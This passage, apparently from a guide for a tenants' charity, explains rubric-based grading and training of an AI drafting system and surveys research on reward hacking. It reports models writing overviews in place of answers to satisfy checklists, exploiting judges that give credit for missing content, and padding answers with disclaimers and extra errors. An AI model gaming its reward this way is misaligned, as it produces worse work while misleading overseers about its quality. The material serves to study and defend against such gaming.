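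The study didn't test the scales where they were developed, so it can't show how much worse they worked elsewhere. But both explanations would apply to the charity's rubric. Its rule about six months' arrears reflects local courts' practices, and people who missed the argument about the man who couldn't sleep may not see why a letter with bad news must offer a phone call. The other charity could start with the list, but it should collect some incidents of its own and repeat the tests.

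Work can also change over time in the same place. The psychologist Edwin Ghiselli argued in *Dimensional Problems of Criteria* (1956) that criteria are dynamic, because the qualities that make up good performance may change as people gain experience. New volunteers' letters might differ mainly in how well they state the law. A year later, when most volunteers know the law, their letters will differ more in tone and judgment. Psychologists have disputed how common such changes are. Barrett, Caldwell and Alexander (1985) re-examined the evidence and found little support for dynamic criteria, partly because unreliable measures can make performance seem to change when it hasn't.

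Replacing an AI drafting system can cause a similar change suddenly, if the new one seldom misstates the law but makes mistakes that the rubric doesn't cover. The charity needs to retest the rubric whenever it changes the drafting system, the judge or the kinds of tenant it serves, and whenever the law changes.

Between those events, the charity can borrow the idea of repeating items from Zhang and colleagues' study. Every three months, it mixes the same 20 letters into the adviser's reading and the judge's. If her marks for those letters vary in both directions, this is ordinary inconsistency. If most of them move in one direction, her standard has probably shifted, and she should compare the old and new marks and decide which the judge should follow. If her marks hold steady while the judge's move, the provider may have changed the model, and she should go back to reading every letter until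 the judge passes the tests again.

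## What happens when the criteria become a training reward

Suppose the supplier of the charity's drafting system offers to train it on the rubric's scores, so that the adviser has fewer letters to correct. A score used this way is a *rubric reward*. So far the rubric has only graded letters from people and systems that had never trained on it. In training, the system would write thousands of letters and learn to write whatever scores well. A gap in the rubric that now causes an occasional wrong verdict could then affect every letter the system writes.

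### From verdicts to an update

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the usual formula. An AI judge, which these papers often call a verifier, checks a reply against each criterion and returns c = 1 for yes or c = 0 for no. If w is the criterion's weight, the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) also allow negative weights for faults. A reply that avoids a fault earns the absolute value of its weight, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights.

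Here is a small rubric for the tenant whose landlord texted her to be out by Friday, with the points the two original replies earn.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first sentence says whether she has to leave on Friday | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| The reply gives her something to do today | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| The reply says that the landlord needs a court order | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The reply names a way to deal with the missed rent | 3 | 3 | 0 |
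| The reply promises that she will win in court | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total out of 20 | | 11 | 17 |

Reply A's reward is 0.55 and Reply B's is 0.85. Most of the studies discussed here train on such rewards using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several replies to the same message, and each reply's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

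Suppose the group also contains Reply F, which adds one line about repayment to Reply B, and Reply G, which adds two pages on court procedure to Reply F. Both earn 1.00. The average is 0.85 and the standard deviation 0.18, so the advantages are −1.63 for A, 0 for B, and +0.82 for both F and G. The adviser would much prefer F to G, but no criterion covers length, so training encourages both replies equally.

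A wrong verdict on one reply can distort how training treats the others. If the judge wrongly accepts Reply A's attached guide as "something to do today", A's reward rises to 0.75 and the average to 0.90. Reply B's advantage then falls from 0 to −0.47, so training discourages B.

### Gains over unaided marks and reward models

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 questions in medicine and a similar number in science. Stronger models wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini used the rubrics to judge the replies. The researchers compared this with having the same judge give a mark out of ten without a rubric. In relative terms, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of physician-written medical rubrics, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The smaller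 gain is in some ways better evidence, because a multiple-choice test isn't scored with a rubric and so can't have the same omissions.

The best method was implicit aggregation, in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark without using the formula. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question.

Expert knowledge also made a difference. In a test that trained on HealthBench's own prompts, training with physicians' rubrics produced a score of 34.8%. AI-written rubrics did about as well (35.9%) if the AI had seen a reference answer, but worse (32.0%) if it hadn't. Training with the unaided marks produced 23.9%. Removing the criteria that named mistakes to avoid made no difference (37.2% either way). Gunjal and colleagues suggest that AI-written criteria of this kind are weak because it takes experience to foresee how an answer will go wrong.

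Learned reward models, which developers fit to people's choices between replies, are the main alternative. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared two of them with checklists. A model read several answers of varying quality to each of 130,000 instructions and listed the ways an answer could fail as checklist items. An AI judge scored two new answers from 0 to 100 on each item, and a small program helped where code could check the item exactly. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then learned to prefer the answer with the higher weighted average. The table gives results on two instruction-following tests: IFEval, which mostly checks format, and InFoBench, which has more open-ended requirements.

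| Source of the reward | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| AI judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

The checklist was the only source of feedback that improved the model on all five of the paper's benchmarks. The title still overstates the result, because Skywork beat the checklist by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation.

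Early in the project, the researchers also saw a model exploit the checklists. It sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, presumably because an overview touches on every item. This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which the reward rises while the work moves away from what the reward was meant to measure. The researchers responded by adding to every checklist a maximum-weight requirement that the answer address the request directly and leave out unnecessary material.

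### Why training widens a gap in the rubric

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem with human workers in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In a simple version of their model, a worker divides her effort between one task that her employer can measure and another that the employer can't. She minds only how much she works in total, and she will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. A fixed wage gives her no reason to favour either task, so she divides her effort as her employer asks.

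Now the employer adds a small bonus for the measured task. The worker earns more for every hour she moves to it and gives up nothing, so she abandons the other task. If the employer needs both, it would have done better to pay no bonus. Holmström and Milgrom discuss the worry that teachers paid by test scores would neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

Some criteria are much easier than others for a model in training to satisfy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a weighted sum rewards each criterion at a fixed rate, regardless of difficulty. A correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care may add no more to the reward than a reminder to drink water, even though a small model often gets the decision wrong and can produce the reminder very easily.

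The paper measured this incentive before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and scoring them again. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Adding a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3 points, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed it by about one point, so the last two effects were no larger than noise. The charity's earlier checks, which add padding and delete deadlines, would show whether its own rubric creates the same incentive.

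Criterion deficiency, the omission of part of the standard, is therefore a bigger problem in training than in grading. The earlier standard for a letter was a + b + c (accuracy, next step and deadline warning). A rubric that covers only a and b might still rank most ordinary letters well. But if training leads to letters that score 1 higher on both a and b and 3 lower on c, the rubric score rises by 2 while the score on the full standard falls by 1. Such letters may have been too rare to matter before training.

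Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical limit on how far the update from a rubric can differ from the update that the complete set of criteria would produce. The limit is the total weight of the missing criteria multiplied by a factor that depends on the model. Halving the missing weight therefore halves the limit, but nobody can calculate it for a real rubric without knowing which criteria are missing.

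Developers can only partly adopt Holmström and Milgrom's remedy of paying no bonus, because a model without a reward learns nothing. They can weaken the incentive by penalising the model for moving far from its starting point. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this penalty and found that it prevented the harm only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning too.

### Credit for requirements that a reply did not meet

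A model can exploit either the judge's mistakes in applying the rubric or the rubric's omissions to raise its reward without improving. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They trained it in each subject once with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a better one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but played no part in training.

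The panel used the same rubrics to find the judge's mistakes. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the cheap judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the cheap judge in much the same way.

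HealthBench scores confirmed the damage. Under the cheap judge, the medical model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. Under the better judge, it reached 0.316 and stayed there. An ordinary accuracy check might not have revealed how much the judges' errors would matter once a model trained against them, because their macro F1 scores against medical experts' verdicts were only about four points apart (76.3 for the cheap judge and 80.2 for the better one).

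The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a compound requirement. For example, a judge might pass a letter that gives a step for today but no time to talk, when the criterion requires both. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer only implied, such as a deadline when a letter says "please act soon". In 29.4%, it accepted related material in place of the exact content, such as a general paragraph on court forms when the tenant needed to know where to send hers. The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors as the better one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Writing one requirement per criterion should help with the compound cases.

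Fan and Yoon (2026) tested the same weakness more directly in *MetaRubric*. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 remove everything that satisfied the criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. They call this "vacuous credit". A letter that doesn't offer a phone call might earn it by saying that the charity is always there to help.

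Running three judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper warning sign. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then calculated how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. As the model improves, the difference in likelihood with and without the rubric should shrink. In all four main runs, this measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. Under the cheap judge, the training reward kept rising and did not show when to stop.

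### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

A better judge did not remove the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers to 500 prompts from the original model and from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

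| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly rewarded what an answer included. Of the weight on 12,956 criteria, 90.2% went to the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. During training, the model went from satisfying 27.6% of the presence criteria to 42.5%, while its share for avoidance criteria slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers increased most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average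 answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

As a model's answers to a given prompt satisfied more presence criteria, they got longer and tended to include more incorrect claims. The proportion of claims that were incorrect hardly changed, so the extra errors came mostly from the added length. They could still harm a tenant who acted on one of them.

When the researchers repeated the analysis on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight goes to avoidance, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. This fits the explanation, but HealthBench also differs in other ways, and the model had not trained on its rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues say their evidence about the cause is correlational. Testing the explanation would require changing the balance of criteria and training again.

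They acknowledge two other limits. The panel consists of models, which may share faults with the judges under study, although its members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human graders usually agree with each other. They also trained each configuration only once, so the results don't show how much training outcomes might vary by chance.

The judges without rubrics also had some criteria. Their instructions named the first five qualities in the table. They also said that a long answer with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate one. That instruction favours the original model and may have inflated the 78.4%. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal in medicine with other models. Two AI judges with no rubric preferred the untrained model in 65.7% and 93.6% of pairs.

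In science, however, one of those two judges preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%. When judges disagree that much, one AI judge's verdict can't establish whether training has helped, and the charity would need the adviser's opinion of the letters.

### Whether adding the criteria up is to blame

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes that missing criteria explain the whole reversal and attributes much of it to the weighted sum. Its main experiments trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the score on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations. Appropriateness was the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to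 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

The proposed remedy is to group the criteria by the stages of the task and give credit for a group only if the reply meets every criterion in it. In the tenant's rubric, the charity could put the first three criteria, which cover what she needs this week, in one group worth 12 points and the other two in a second group worth 8. Under the weighted sum, a reply that gives her nothing to do today but meets every other criterion earns 16 out of 20, only one point less than Reply B. With groups, that reply loses the whole first group and earns 8. Reply B loses the second group because it fails to mention repayment, and earns 12.

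Grouping gives the drafting system much more to gain from learning hard criteria than easy ones. If the system gives a correct action for today in only one letter in five, an easy criterion in the same group earns credit in only one letter in five. The full method also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's credit if it applies.

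To isolate the effect of adding, the researchers kept every criterion word for word and changed only how they combined them.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
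| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One group containing everything | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Shorter answers barely helped, so length alone was not the cause. Grouping the criteria without changing them recovered about a third of the loss (8.9 of 28.1 points), which is good evidence that summing them caused part of it. The paper attributes the rest mainly to the reward still adding the groups together. Its own results make this doubtful, because putting all the criteria in one group removed that addition and recovered no more. The model did have less to learn from in that version, since about two-thirds of its comparison groups contained only identical rewards. Missing criteria are still a plausible cause of much of the loss.

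The effect also varied by subject. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue in a separate comparison, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

These results complicate the earlier advice to judge each criterion separately and add up the scores with ordinary software. That is still sensible for grading, because staff can see why a letter lost points. In training, though, adding up separate scores lets a model make up for a serious failure with easy extras. A single overall mark did well both here and in *Rubrics as Rewards*, but it leaves the judge to decide the trade-offs. Groups of criteria seem better for the charity, because its staff can read them and decide which criteria belong together.

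### Matching the remedy to the error

Three other remedies work during training, each on a different part of the problem. The gains in the table are not comparable because the models and tests differ.

| Remedy | Error it mainly addresses | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped criteria (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*) | Easy criteria offset a critical failure | Appropriateness of 36.8 instead of 26.0, against 54.1 before training |
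| New criteria during training (Rezaei and colleagues) | The rubric omits something | AlpacaEval win rate of 55.0% instead of 46.4% |
| Random omission of criteria (Yang and colleagues) | The model learns shortcuts that fool the judge | Stronger judge's score up 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science for the largest model |
| Evidence checks and revised criteria (Fan and Yoon) | The judge credits missing content, or the wording is vague | HealthBench-Hard accuracy up 2.5 to 3.2 points over ordinary GRPO |

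Only the method from Rezaei and colleagues tries to fill gaps in the rubric. At each training step, a language model compares eight pairs of responses, with one response in each pair from the current model and the other from an earlier version, and adds about eight weighted criteria. Some of these criteria discouraged padding, such as one against "over-specification and over-enumeration". The method also did better than adding the same requirement to every rubric, as the checklist researchers had done.

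The improvement looks smaller on AlpacaEval's other win rate, which corrects for judges' preference for longer answers. By that measure, the original model scored 28.2%, the model trained on fixed human-written rubrics 28.0%, and the model with added criteria 30.4%. Training on the fixed rubrics raised the uncorrected win rate from 30.0% to 46.4%, but nearly all of that gain may have come from longer answers.

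Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, keep the rubric unchanged but ignore a random 30% to 50% of its criteria at each training step. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair. A model that uses a standard list of headings to satisfy "well organised" is no longer rewarded for it every time. If a rubric contains two versions of one requirement, dropping each with probability 0.5 removes both only a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which worked better.

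Random omission can't supply a missing criterion, since on average it reduces the influence of every listed criterion equally. It also only slows the decline. On the science test, the largest model's score from the stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak without random omission and 16.4 points with it, and the two peaks were similar. A developer who could have a stronger judge check the model regularly might do as well without random omission by keeping the highest-scoring version.

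Fan and Yoon change both the judge's task and the rubric. For each criterion, the judge scores whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it, and the lowest of the three scores counts. Between stages of training, the method moves weight towards kinds of criteria that the model often fails, but an optional criterion never outweighs an essential one. The method may also clarify a criterion, for example by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". A revision is kept only if it improves agreement with a reference panel on other responses and keeps the original meaning. Requiring the same meaning guards against drift, but it also stops the method from adding a requirement nobody thought of.

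The researchers' evidence is mixed. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score on HealthBench-Hard by 1.2 points, and freezing the rubric lowered it by 3.2, so checking evidence and updating the rubric both seem to help. But for one of the three models, a different training algorithm with an ordinary rubric scored slightly higher than the full method (13.28 against 13.02), and each result comes from a single run. When the researchers trained a fresh model on the final rubric alone, it scored 9.04, barely above the untrained model's 8.83, so the charity couldn't expect to get the same benefit by buying such a rubric from another organisation.

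Changing the criteria's weights during training can also backfire. Yang and colleagues tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which a model's responses differ most. Late in training, it scored 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training. They suggest that the method increased the pressure on criteria the model was already learning to exploit. Fan and Yoon's method measures failures in a separate grading pass, which may be why its changes did less harm.

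Adding a penalty for long letters would work for the charity only if the judge can recognise padding. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini-3-Flash on 100 invented chatbot conversations, it identified 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. An ordinary program can count words more reliably, although it can't distinguish a necessary paragraph from a useless one.

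Some faults take less work to fix before training starts. *RubricArmor* (2026), which writes bad answers to expose loopholes, repairs the rubric at that stage, so developers can combine it with the remedies above. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn that when a method revises the rubric as the model changes, the rubric and the model can reinforce each other, and the criteria can drift towards what the model already does. The adviser should therefore approve any new criterion before the supplier trains on it, as she would for grading.

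If the charity accepts the supplier's offer, it should keep one test that doesn't depend on the rubric. At intervals during training, the adviser could read 20 pairs of letters, one from the original system and one from the current version, and pick the better letter in each pair without seeing the rubric or knowing which system wrote which. If the two versions were equally good, she would pick the original's letter in 15 or more pairs only about 2% of the time. If she does, the charity should stop the training, even if the rubric scores have risen, and ask her what the newer letters got wrong.
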